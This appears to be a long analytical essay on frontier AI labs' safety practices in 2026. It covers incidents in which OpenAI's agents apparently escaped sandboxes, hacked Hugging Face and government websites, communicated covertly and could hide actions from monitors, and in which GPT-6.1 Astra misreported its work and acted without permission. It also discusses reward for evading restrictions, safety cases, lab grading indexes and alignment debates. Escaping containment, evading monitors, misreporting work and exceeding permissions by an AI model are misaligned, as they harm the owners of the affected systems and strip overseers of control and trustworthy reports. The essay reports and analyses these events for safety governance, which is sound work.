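Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws, escaped from their sandboxes and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated from each other, the problem a team had first seen in May. OpenAI repaired what they found and resumed training on 1 October. It reported no route to the internet that agents could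 "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

The public didn't hear about the restart until 23 October, three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had published the findings of their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, including a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the repairs, so OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to continue.

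### Telling the people affected

When an agent has been inside somebody else's system, the owner needs to know quickly so they can change passwords and look for damage. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack only a day after finding the evidence, but it was much slower with some of the other incidents.

In the second half of September, Transluce, an outside evaluator, revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hacked American and Australian government websites, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). By then OpenAI had been reviewing its models' past activity for about two months. It may have warned the Australian government privately before Transluce's disclosure, but the Australian public learned of the hacking from an American research lab. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity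 by its agents. A review on that scale takes time, but the delay left some of those organisations unaware that they had anything to check.

Other labs have had similar trouble. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a break-in by Meta's Muse model during a badly configured test and three by Google's Gemini in May. Google disclosed the Gemini break-ins in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

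### What the independent investigators could examine

Almost everything the public knows about who at OpenAI saw what, and when, comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents rather than the company. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

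The researchers' agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which was after the May sighting and the June decision. OpenAI could also redact anything non-public, though the researchers reported that, apart from the redactions they noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They praised OpenAI for giving them access so early.

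A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that, for a full investigation, investigators should be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. They would need the interviews most to find out what failed in the organisation. Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly reported asking the people on call in June why they let the evaluation continue.

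The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company moved safety work back into its research organisation. There is no public evidence that this reorganisation caused the missed warnings, most of which came earlier, but it is unlikely to have helped staff know whom to tell.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

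In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as its most aligned model yet. In one test based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported that Astra never did. Less than a month after the release, the company announced that it would not release the next version.

In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had tried to train out these habits after July. Their return in the next version suggests that a lab can't assume a model is aligned just because its predecessor was.

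OpenAI made the decision based on test results, before any customer could use the model. It had fairly little to lose, since it already had a new flagship on sale and planned to train later models from the same base. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. An assistant that lies about its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons for the decision. The case is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

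### Safety cases before training

In late September OpenAI also proposed writing a safety case before each frontier training run. Labs have usually discussed safety cases for releasing or using a finished model. A case for training has to be made before the model exists, so its authors must argue from earlier models and from the precautions around the run. thezvi summarises what they would have to cover:

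- **Training tasks:** staff check the data and the automatic graders, and study earlier runs, to make sure that training won't reward cheating.
- **Behaviour:** tests measure how well aligned the model is, including under the worst conditions, and look for signs that it recognises a test and behaves differently.
- **Chain of thought:** training must not shape the model's written reasoning. Otherwise the model might learn to write harmless reasoning while doing something else, and monitors would be useless.
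- **Containment and monitoring:** the model can't get out, and somebody will notice if it tries.
- **Stopping:** the lab can pause the run or return to an earlier version.
- **What could still go wrong:** the authors list the remaining risks, and staff record their dissent by imagining that the run has failed and explaining why.

The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the case. OpenAI would investigate the cause of any misbehaviour during the run and publish what it learned.

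If OpenAI had written such a case in May for the model behind the July attack, the section on containment would probably have been wrong, because the company had tested its sandbox and trusted it. The review of training tasks might have helped more, because OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around its restrictions, for example by copying a program it should have rebuilt. The section on monitoring would have been the most useful, because OpenAI would have had to explain why no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning. But the attack happened during an evaluation, so the case would have had to cover tests of the model as well as its training.

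All three judges are senior managers at OpenAI, and two are responsible for research. The third, the head of safety, may not be very independent of the other two now that the safety department is part of research. thezvi would add the board and ordinary technical staff. An outside evaluator would be a better addition, because all of these people work for OpenAI or oversee it on behalf of its owners.

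He also wants attempts to count as incidents even if they are stopped. This is sensible, since a company that records only successful escapes will overlook most of its near misses. He thought the plan would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice if the company actually carried it out, but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. This goal doesn't settle what happens to a run if nobody has accepted its safety case. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes that reinforcement learning has to go ahead and then tries to limit the incidents. He thinks it should first guarantee that training won't interfere with other people's systems, and forgo the training if it can't.

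### Thresholds for the whole industry

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay quoted by Willison (2026) that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI. He added that this reason must not excuse recklessness, and called racing ahead at all costs absurd.

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Safeguards would have to be in place before systems crossed each threshold. They reasoned that even an AI that shares people's goals could become hard to control if nobody understood its decisions well enough to challenge them. According to Business Standard, OpenAI suggested using monitorability, or how well people can still follow what a model is doing, to help decide when to add safeguards. The company also wanted common standards, so that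 labs that take more time over safety don't lose out to faster rivals. It said its September pause had set it back against competitors.

Shared thresholds would remove the excuse that a rival is about to do the same thing anyway, but they would need a measure that every lab accepts. Nobody has agreed on how much more capable than people a system should be allowed to become. Anthropic couldn't find clear thresholds even for biological weapons, where it knew what it was looking for.

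A threshold based only on capability would also have missed some of OpenAI's own problems. The research model behind the July attack was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it was less honest and less restrained than the model before it, and OpenAI did not claim it was too capable. Monitorability is therefore a better candidate for the basis of a threshold, though it depends on the monitors being switched on.

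### Can OpenAI stop before the damage?

In OpenAI's favor, it stopped several times although stopping hurt it and no court or regulator forced it to. It slowed Astra because of test results, although Astra had harmed nobody, and it rejected GPT-6.1 Astra before release. It also seems to have become much faster at reacting, since it took eight weeks to act on the first signs of trouble in May and less than a day in September. All of this is consistent with the company having learned something.

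The case against OpenAI is that it needed an accident before it would act, and a lab that learns this way is safe only as long as each accident is small enough to survive. OpenAI stopped its most important training only after its agents had attacked another company, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI decided to slow Astra 18 days after tracing the attack to its own agents, so nobody can tell whether the test results alone would have led to that decision. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

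Some critics also doubt the company's motives. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst quoted by the Associated Press, thinks the leading labs talk about caution to impress investors and keep smaller rivals out. Daniel Kokotajlo told the same reporter that the talk was a way to dissipate the political will for effective action. These suspicions fit OpenAI's essays better than its halts, because OpenAI could have sounded careful without giving up 11 days of training.

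Others think OpenAI should have stopped for much longer. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argued in August that the situation had become so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone at a frontier lab to do capabilities research, even if other labs continued. He thought one lab stopping would make it easier for the others to stop. thezvi wasn't convinced, but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until it had guardrails approved by a third party. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on industry-wide rules.

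On the evidence so far, OpenAI can stop quickly once something has visibly gone wrong, and it can reject a model that does badly in tests. It has not yet stopped an expensive training run over a staff objection or a failed safety case while customers were waiting for the result and there had been no recent accident.

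## How outside assessors have graded the labs, 2023 to 2026

Several groups grade the labs so that people don't have to follow every halt and incident themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known grades in its AI Safety Index, which has had four editions since late 2024. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+.

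The Index covers who makes decisions, how safely staff can report problems, and whether a company has a plan for controlling very powerful AI. Much of it concerns other things, such as privacy and watermarks, and no assessor set out to measure operational adequacy.

### How the Institute grades a company

The Institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Six indicators cover risk assessment, such as whether outsiders test a model before release. Nine cover current harms, including benchmark results and military use. Safety frameworks, governance and existential safety have four indicators each, and information sharing has ten. Existential safety covers a company's plans and research for keeping control of AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

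Most of the evidence comes from public sources, such as model documentation, research papers, company policies and news reports. In April 2026 the Institute also sent the companies 35 questions about matters they seldom disclose, including whistleblower rules and safeguards on internal use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and gave everything to seven experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford.

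Each expert graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades, and kept the individual grades confidential. It asked the experts to apply absolute standards instead of ranking the companies. For example, a B for governance means defined roles and accountability with minor gaps, and a D for existential safety means a weak strategy with vague or incomplete plans.

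| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, but differences this small mean very little. The low grades for existential safety matter more. Anthropic was one of the two best, yet one reviewer called its plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

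Averaging the domain grades is reasonable for a general rating but a poor way to judge operational adequacy, because failing one condition can cancel the benefit of meeting the others. If each company's overall grade were its worst domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six an F.

### Grades since 2024

| | Late 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
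|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

Most of the improvement came between the first two editions. The Institute also cut the indicators from 42 to 33 in that period and replaced part of the panel, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was real. Only four of the seven experts from 2024 were on the panel in 2026.

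The last two editions are easier to compare because they share 35 indicators and most of the reviewers stayed. The two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, both belong to the current harms domain. Grades in that domain had already fallen considerably in December 2025, largely because of incidents involving ChatGPT, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

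The leading companies' grades have hardly changed since mid-2025, but their models have become much more capable. Safeguards that deserved a C in 2025 may deserve a lower grade when applied to 2026 models, so a company could keep the same grade while becoming less adequate.

### Four companies weaken their promises to pause

In the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat in February had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers objected most to making safety conditional on what competitors do, because every company can then use another's conduct to justify its own.

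Google DeepMind went furthest in weakening its commitment to pause. In its first framework, from 2024, it wrote that "we would put on hold further deployment or development" if it lacked the right safeguards. In the next version, it wrote that its response "may involve" such a hold. The framework has contained no commitment to pause since version 3.0.

Meta's 2025 framework required the company to stop developing any model that reached the "Critical" threshold. In April 2026 Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at that threshold, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the lower "High" threshold.

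The reviewers' case against OpenAI is weaker, and grouping it with Google DeepMind makes its retreat look larger than it was. OpenAI originally promised to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. In 2025 it loosened that rule by adding an exception for cases where a rival releases a dangerous model. But in the same framework, OpenAI still promised to halt development of "Critical" models until safeguards were ready.

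These changes are hard to reconcile with what the four companies promised governments. In May 2024 they were among 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep its promise by making them vague or high.

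Seven of the nine companies in the Index signed the Seoul commitments, all except DeepSeek and Alibaba. The deadline for publishing a framework was February 2025. By June 2026 five of the seven had published one, but Z.ai and Mistral hadn't. Anthropic told the Institute that it had put most of its framework into practice. The Institute can't verify such statements and has to assume official reports are truthful.

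### What other assessors measure

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades only the published safety frameworks. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. Almost none of the frameworks specified a capability level at which the company would pause development.

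METR has compared frontier AI safety policies without grading them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows which policies include, for example, conditions for halting development or protections for model weights. This helps readers find the relevant clause, but a policy counts as including an element whether its rule is strict or vague.

AI Lab Watch, a website run by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, graded companies on what they were doing to prevent extreme risks, including on their security. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, so it doesn't cover the halts or break-ins of 2026. The Institute still uses his list of the companies' safety research, with later papers added.

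*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public disclosures to score 16 companies on the commitments made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies got zero. Because the scores reflect only public disclosures, a company that got zero may still protect its weights.

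OpenAI's first place in that study is consistent with its C from the Institute. The White House commitments included modest steps, such as rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and OpenAI had published evidence on most of them. The commitments did not include producing a credible plan to control superintelligence.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which academic researchers published in February 2026, examined products instead of companies. Only four of the 30 agents it covered had agent-specific safety documentation. The index is useful to a customer choosing an agent, but it covers almost nothing about how the developers are run.

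### Why two assessors ranked Google DeepMind differently

In July 2025, SaferAI gave Meta 22 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, TIME reported. The same month, the Institute gave Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google had done some good safety research but scored poorly because it made few firm commitments. The Institute's panel counted that research, along with outside testing and public disclosure.

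Both rankings were reasonable. A lab with excellent researchers and weak promises does well in the Index and badly with SaferAI. An adequate project would need good research to work out how to align a model, and firm promises that could stop a launch.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the reports did not account for all the company's safety work. Any assessment based on published material probably has this problem, and Google DeepMind could fix much of it by publishing more.

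### Disclosure and conduct

The five companies that answered the Institute's survey took the top five places in 2026. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition, and fell from fourth to seventh. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's score directly, because it is one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the Institute itself organised. Among the companies in the Index, only Z.ai's chief executive had signed it.

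Leaving out the information-sharing domain would lower the top three companies' averages by only about 0.12 to 0.15 points, calculated from their letter grades, and would not change their order. Disclosure affects grades more through the other five domains, because reviewers can give credit only for what they can see. The Institute admits that it can't assess how well companies protect their weights, because they rarely publish this information, so a company could get the highest grade in the Index while a foreign intelligence service was copying its models.

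The whistleblower policy scores show how hard it is to grade conduct. Google scored 5.6 out of 10, almost level with Anthropic's 5.7, for a policy it described in the survey but hasn't made public. Meta scored 4.7 while it was using an arbitration order to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, from promoting her critical memoir, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. The panel lowered Meta's governance grade for this, but it could do so only because the dispute was public.

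OpenAI's agents provide a more serious example. The reviewers' evidence included OpenAI's description of a monitor that watches its internal coding agents. In late May, before the Institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI staff saw the first warning of the Hugging Face attack. In July, the month of the attack, the panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The reviewers could not have known about the warning, because it had not been made public and OpenAI's policies would not have revealed it.

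The Future of Life Institute also lists changes that it thinks could raise each company's grade "with relatively modest effort". Some would be valuable, such as removing OpenAI leaders' power to override their safety advisers. Others, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, could improve a grade without changing what happens to an employee who uses the policy.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panellists share its concerns. A panel of sceptics would probably have given higher grades for existential safety, or left the domain out. The assessors' views affect the grades more than the underlying facts, which anyone can check, for example by comparing Google DeepMind's old and new promises.

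Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights. It argued that its customers can add the controls they need, and that open models stop a handful of companies from deciding in secret what is safe. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral still hasn't published the framework it promised at Seoul.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He cited the rise in participation, from almost no interest at first to more than half the companies. If he is right, the Index may do more good by making executives answer awkward questions than by ranking their companies.

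### The six conditions in 2023 and late 2026

No assessor has graded the labs on the six conditions of 2017. The comparison below is the author's own, and others could reasonably fill in some cells differently. "Documented" means the entry has support from published rules, court records, outside reviews, credible news reports or a company's admission against its own interest. "Claimed" means the entry depends mainly on a lab's word. "Unknown" means there is too little public evidence to judge.

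| Condition | Leading labs, 2023 | OpenAI, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 | Google DeepMind, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Documented: OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive but couldn't make it last | Documented: a board committee can halt releases; the chief executive decides most other questions | Documented: a trust elects most directors; the chief executive has the final say on risk assessments | Unknown: it isn't clear who could halt a model against the executives' wishes |
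| Closure | Documented: OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design, while Google DeepMind still published freely | Documented: staff on one project had to check who was cleared to discuss it | Claimed: the most sensitive research is moving to restricted environments | Documented: it delays some important papers by six months |
| Opsec | Documented: a hacker copied internal discussions at OpenAI | Documented: its own agents escaped from isolated environments | Claimed: defences against most criminals, and more than 18,000 repairs | Unknown: it has published targets but not results |
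| Common good commitment | Claimed: OpenAI and Anthropic had missions to benefit humanity | Documented: directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions | Documented: it gave up a military contract to keep two limits on use | Claimed: its leaders speak about the danger, but it has no special legal duty |
| Alignment mindset | Unknown: the labs published safety research, which doesn't settle the question | Unknown: 28 relevant papers since 2023 | Unknown: 46 relevant papers since 2023 | Unknown: 40 relevant papers since 2023 |
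| Resources | Documented: OpenAI had the strongest model, and a rival caught up within about a year | Claimed: only months separate the leading American labs, by Amodei's estimate | Claimed: a lead of several months in early 2026, much of it given up | Claimed: the same estimate applies |

No public evidence shows that any of the three labs has reached Yudkowsky's adequate level on any condition, though Anthropic may be the closest on several.

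Formal command has changed the most since 2023, because the labs have written down who decides, though the rules are still changing. Under the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and release, but the chief executive makes the final determination, according to the Future of Life Institute. But if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its rivals are more dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. That requirement could give the trustees real influence over a launch, but only if the company admits that this was its reason.

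Yudkowsky's adequate level requires that the people in command understand the danger, and written rules can't establish that they do. The halts of 2026 are better evidence of that understanding than anything the labs had done by 2023, but most of the halts were short, and OpenAI's longest training pauses followed accidents.

The evidence on common good commitment is mixed. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Giving up that money is better evidence of commitment than a mission statement. Later, a journalist asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children in Iran. He said that such a use would not break Anthropic's rules because a human had made the final decision. He also said he didn't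 know how Claude had been used, which limits how much restraint the company can show.

Legal status can be misleading too. xAI registered as a benefit corporation in 2023 and dropped that status in May 2024. According to the Institute, it continued to describe itself to a court as a benefit corporation for another year.

Closure has tightened since 2023. Opsec may also have improved, but the public evidence is mostly failures and the labs' own lists of repairs. Grading opsec on this evidence risks rewarding labs for announcing repairs and penalizing them for admitting failures.

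Nobody has found a good public measure of alignment mindset. Counting papers favours labs that publish, and a lab could publish many papers without addressing the failure that matters. The Institute's reviewers tried to judge the labs' approach directly, and one criticised their reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, because "detection is not prevention". This criticism is close to Yudkowsky's distinction between guarding against failures one can imagine and understanding why a system is safe.

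A lab with such an understanding could probably put a number on the risk. The Institute looked for quantitative safety plans at all nine companies and found none. Russell, quoted by Cumming, wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He says the companies admit that the risk could be one in ten or higher. Even spread evenly over ten years, a one-in-ten risk would be about a million times his limit. Russell's standard may be too strict for a new technology, but that risk would also far exceed a much looser limit.

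Resources may be the only condition that has got worse. OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 lasted about a year, and the leads of 2026 are even shorter, far below the two years Yudkowsky considers adequate. This is partly because caution shortens a lead, as it did when Anthropic held back Mythos. A lab that did better on the other conditions would probably have to give up more of its lead.

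## The case that demanding standards are unnecessary

By late 2026 no frontier lab had publicly shown that it met any of the six conditions at Yudkowsky's adequate level, yet no lab had caused a catastrophe. The labs may have been lucky, or their models may still be too weak to cause one, but the standard may also be stricter than the danger requires. The people who have argued along these lines include alignment researchers who think an AI takeover is a serious possibility.

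### Learning from failures that do little harm

Yudkowsky set strict levels partly because he thought a project would get only one serious attempt at aligning an AI that could overpower its makers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agrees that there would be only one such attempt, but argues that researchers can learn from earlier ones. For example, they can use a model too weak to do anything terrible to study how models learn to behave well only when somebody is watching.

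He expects progress to be gradual enough for this to work. He thinks AIs will improve themselves by doing ordinary research, as people do, and will gradually get better at it. Before any AI can design molecular machines, a slightly weaker one will have done something slightly less impressive, because training selects against systems that hide their abilities. He also thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it will be greatly speeding up alignment research too.

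Christiano also rejects the idea that someone must perform one decisive act, like melting the world's GPUs. Aligned AIs could reduce the danger by improving alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need in order to grow. If he is right, no single project needs a two-year lead or a veto over every use of AGI, and the private opinions of a project's leaders matter much less.

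Christiano's essay is still a poor argument for relaxing standards. He points out that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem "vastly harder", though it affects the scientific problem much less. In 2019 he thought it was a toss-up whether humanity would meet such a challenge, and the response to COVID lowered his confidence.

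The incidents of 2026 partly fit his prediction. According to Freedom Bunker, a website that reposts news and commentary, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in late July. Misbehaviour in about one run in twelve is common enough to study while the damage is small. But a lab can't learn from a failure it hasn't noticed. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs before it announced that Claude had broken into three organisations, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to act on the first signs of its agents' misbehaviour. Learning from errors requires staff who look for them and somebody with the authority to stop work, so it depends on some of the conditions it is supposed to replace.

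*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* replies that steady, predictable improvement might still end in a jump to superintelligence. A lab that wants AI to help with alignment would have to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. Christiano's gradual path therefore still needs a lab willing to halt just when its models are most useful for getting ahead.

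Amodei has moved some way towards this reply. In his November essay, he rejects the comparison of AI development to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the people who build AI can change the odds. That is an optimistic view of what competent builders can do, but he had already concluded in September that investing in prevention was not enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

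Two measurements would help settle the disagreement. The first is whether a habit that developers train out of one model stays out of the next few, more capable ones. If it does, ordinary trial and error is working. The dishonesty that returned in GPT-6.1 Astra is a bad sign, but it is only one case. The second is whether labs are shortening the time from first warning to response faster than AI is shortening the time between models. OpenAI reacted much faster in September than in the summer, though the September problem was easier to see.

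### How far luck could go

Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) makes the bolder claim that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is above 10 per cent even with very little "dignity", which means roughly how competently humanity handles the danger. Karnofsky's estimate is for a future in which the research fields devoted to misaligned AI don't grow and nobody has a surprising insight.

He starts with AI about as capable as a person. Aligning such a system might be easy, since a model that learns mostly by predicting human writing could pick up human concepts, including "do what my supervisor is hoping for". Labs could add fairly obvious precautions, such as training some AIs to argue that other AIs are dangerous. If this worked, aligned AIs would soon greatly outnumber misaligned ones. They might then find an alignment method that also works for stronger systems, produce proof of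 danger that persuades governments to act, or fix so many security holes that owners could contain even a very capable AI.

Karnofsky expects all this to look terrible up close. He says the same of smallpox eradication, and of whatever has prevented nuclear detonations outside tests since 1945. A lab with mediocre security and some reckless employees might still get through the critical period.

He lists three common objections. AI could become too capable for people to supervise before they have aligned AI to help them, capable AI might almost inevitably develop ambitious goals, and a few misaligned AIs might do fatal damage even if aligned ones outnumber them. He thinks each objection is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. If each independently has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and any one being right would be fatal, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.6³, or about 22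 per cent. That is enough to support his claim, but the remaining 78 per cent chance of a fatal outcome is far too high to accept.

Karnofsky wrote the essay to argue against the view that humanity is at the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve, where most improvements hardly matter. Yudkowsky had put DeepMind there in 2017. If humanity is already on the rising part, every bit of security or caution helps, and a lab that can't reach the adequate level should still try to get closer.

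One of the circumstances he considered favourable has since weakened. In 2023 the best models got a great deal of pretraining and very little reinforcement learning, which he thought was good for safety. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and labs now get much of their progress from training after pretraining. OpenAI found that some of this later training had rewarded a model for getting round its restrictions.

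The best reply to arguments from moderate odds comes from Shlegeris, who used to make them. In *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, he admits that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI takeover is. That figure had begun to feel comfortable because he had once believed the risk was much higher and had spent a lot of time arguing with people who still believed it. He noticed the mistake mostly by talking to Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who works on safety standards for labs, and realised that the sort of plan he had described probably wasn't robust enough to meet such standards.

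### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris also describes what safety staff might do if their company never becomes adequate. The company in this scenario talks vaguely about the risks of AGI but doesn't take misalignment seriously, though ten of its employees do. They have little political capital, so they have to make it easier for the company to leave them alone than to dismiss them.

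Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people inside an AI company could reduce the risk substantially. He sometimes imagines them having 3 per cent of the company's computing power. Anything they ask of other employees has to be very simple, because a measure that gets in somebody's way won't last, but they can use complicated methods within their own team. People outside the company can help by doing research that the ten can adopt, and careful companies that have fallen behind might do more good this way than by perfecting their own models.

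Several commenters doubted the organisational part of this. Rohin Shah, drawing on his experience at Google, thought almost anything useful would disturb someone else's work. He also thought 3 per cent of the computing power was too generous an estimate. Greenblatt had reasoned that ten researchers out of a thousand might get 1 per cent, and somewhat more if their proposals were obviously reasonable. Shah expected them to get less than their share, perhaps 0.3 per cent, because other teams' work would be worth more to the company. Another commenter, Zac, suspected that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received as much as 3 per cent.

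The Superalignment team is a discouraging precedent, since managers routinely refused its requests even though it had a public promise and the chief scientist to argue for it. Shlegeris's ten people would have neither, though they would also ask for much less.

Shah conceded that the ten might be able to monitor the company's AIs after the fact, which would delay hardly anyone. Monitoring at OpenAI recently used about 20 units of computing power for every 100 units of monitored work. At that rate, a team with 3 per cent of the company's computing power could monitor work that uses another 15 per cent. With 0.3 per cent, it could monitor only 1.5 per cent. The team would need to choose carefully what to monitor, for example by starting with tests of hacking ability, which OpenAI left unmonitored in July.

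Even a good monitor is little use if the ten can't see the dangerous work or reach anyone who can stop it. A commenter warned that a company might keep its teams apart, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or run its most important project with a tiny trusted group. Shah thought poor communication was normal in any fast-moving company of more than a thousand people, so a warning could get lost even if nobody hid anything.

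Shlegeris concedes that some of the ten would need unusual political skill. He claims only that ten people are much better than none, which is surely right. But he presents the scenario as frighteningly plausible, not as a replacement for a responsible company. The ten could lower the chance of a disaster and still be unable to stop a training run.

Labs could test how much a ten-person safety team achieves by recording every safety measure it proposes, the resources each one needs, and whether it is still in use a year later. If most of the measures that need few resources stay in place after first conflicting with a product deadline, Shlegeris is right about careless companies. If they stay in place only where senior managers defend them, those managers matter more than the team.

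### Courts, regulators and insurers

Society doesn't usually rely on a company's character to keep its products safe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That leaves time for familiar controls such as audits, limited permissions and circuit breakers. Many of the best defences don't depend on the AI's developer. An email filter, for instance, can block a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

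People who consider demanding standards unnecessary also think markets and regulators can reward safety. Among makers of self-driving cars, the more careful companies did better, and California suspended the permit of one competitor, Cruise, after the company withheld details of an accident. If other industries work like this, a lab needs only ordinary prudence, because markets and regulators will supply any further pressure it needs to be safe.

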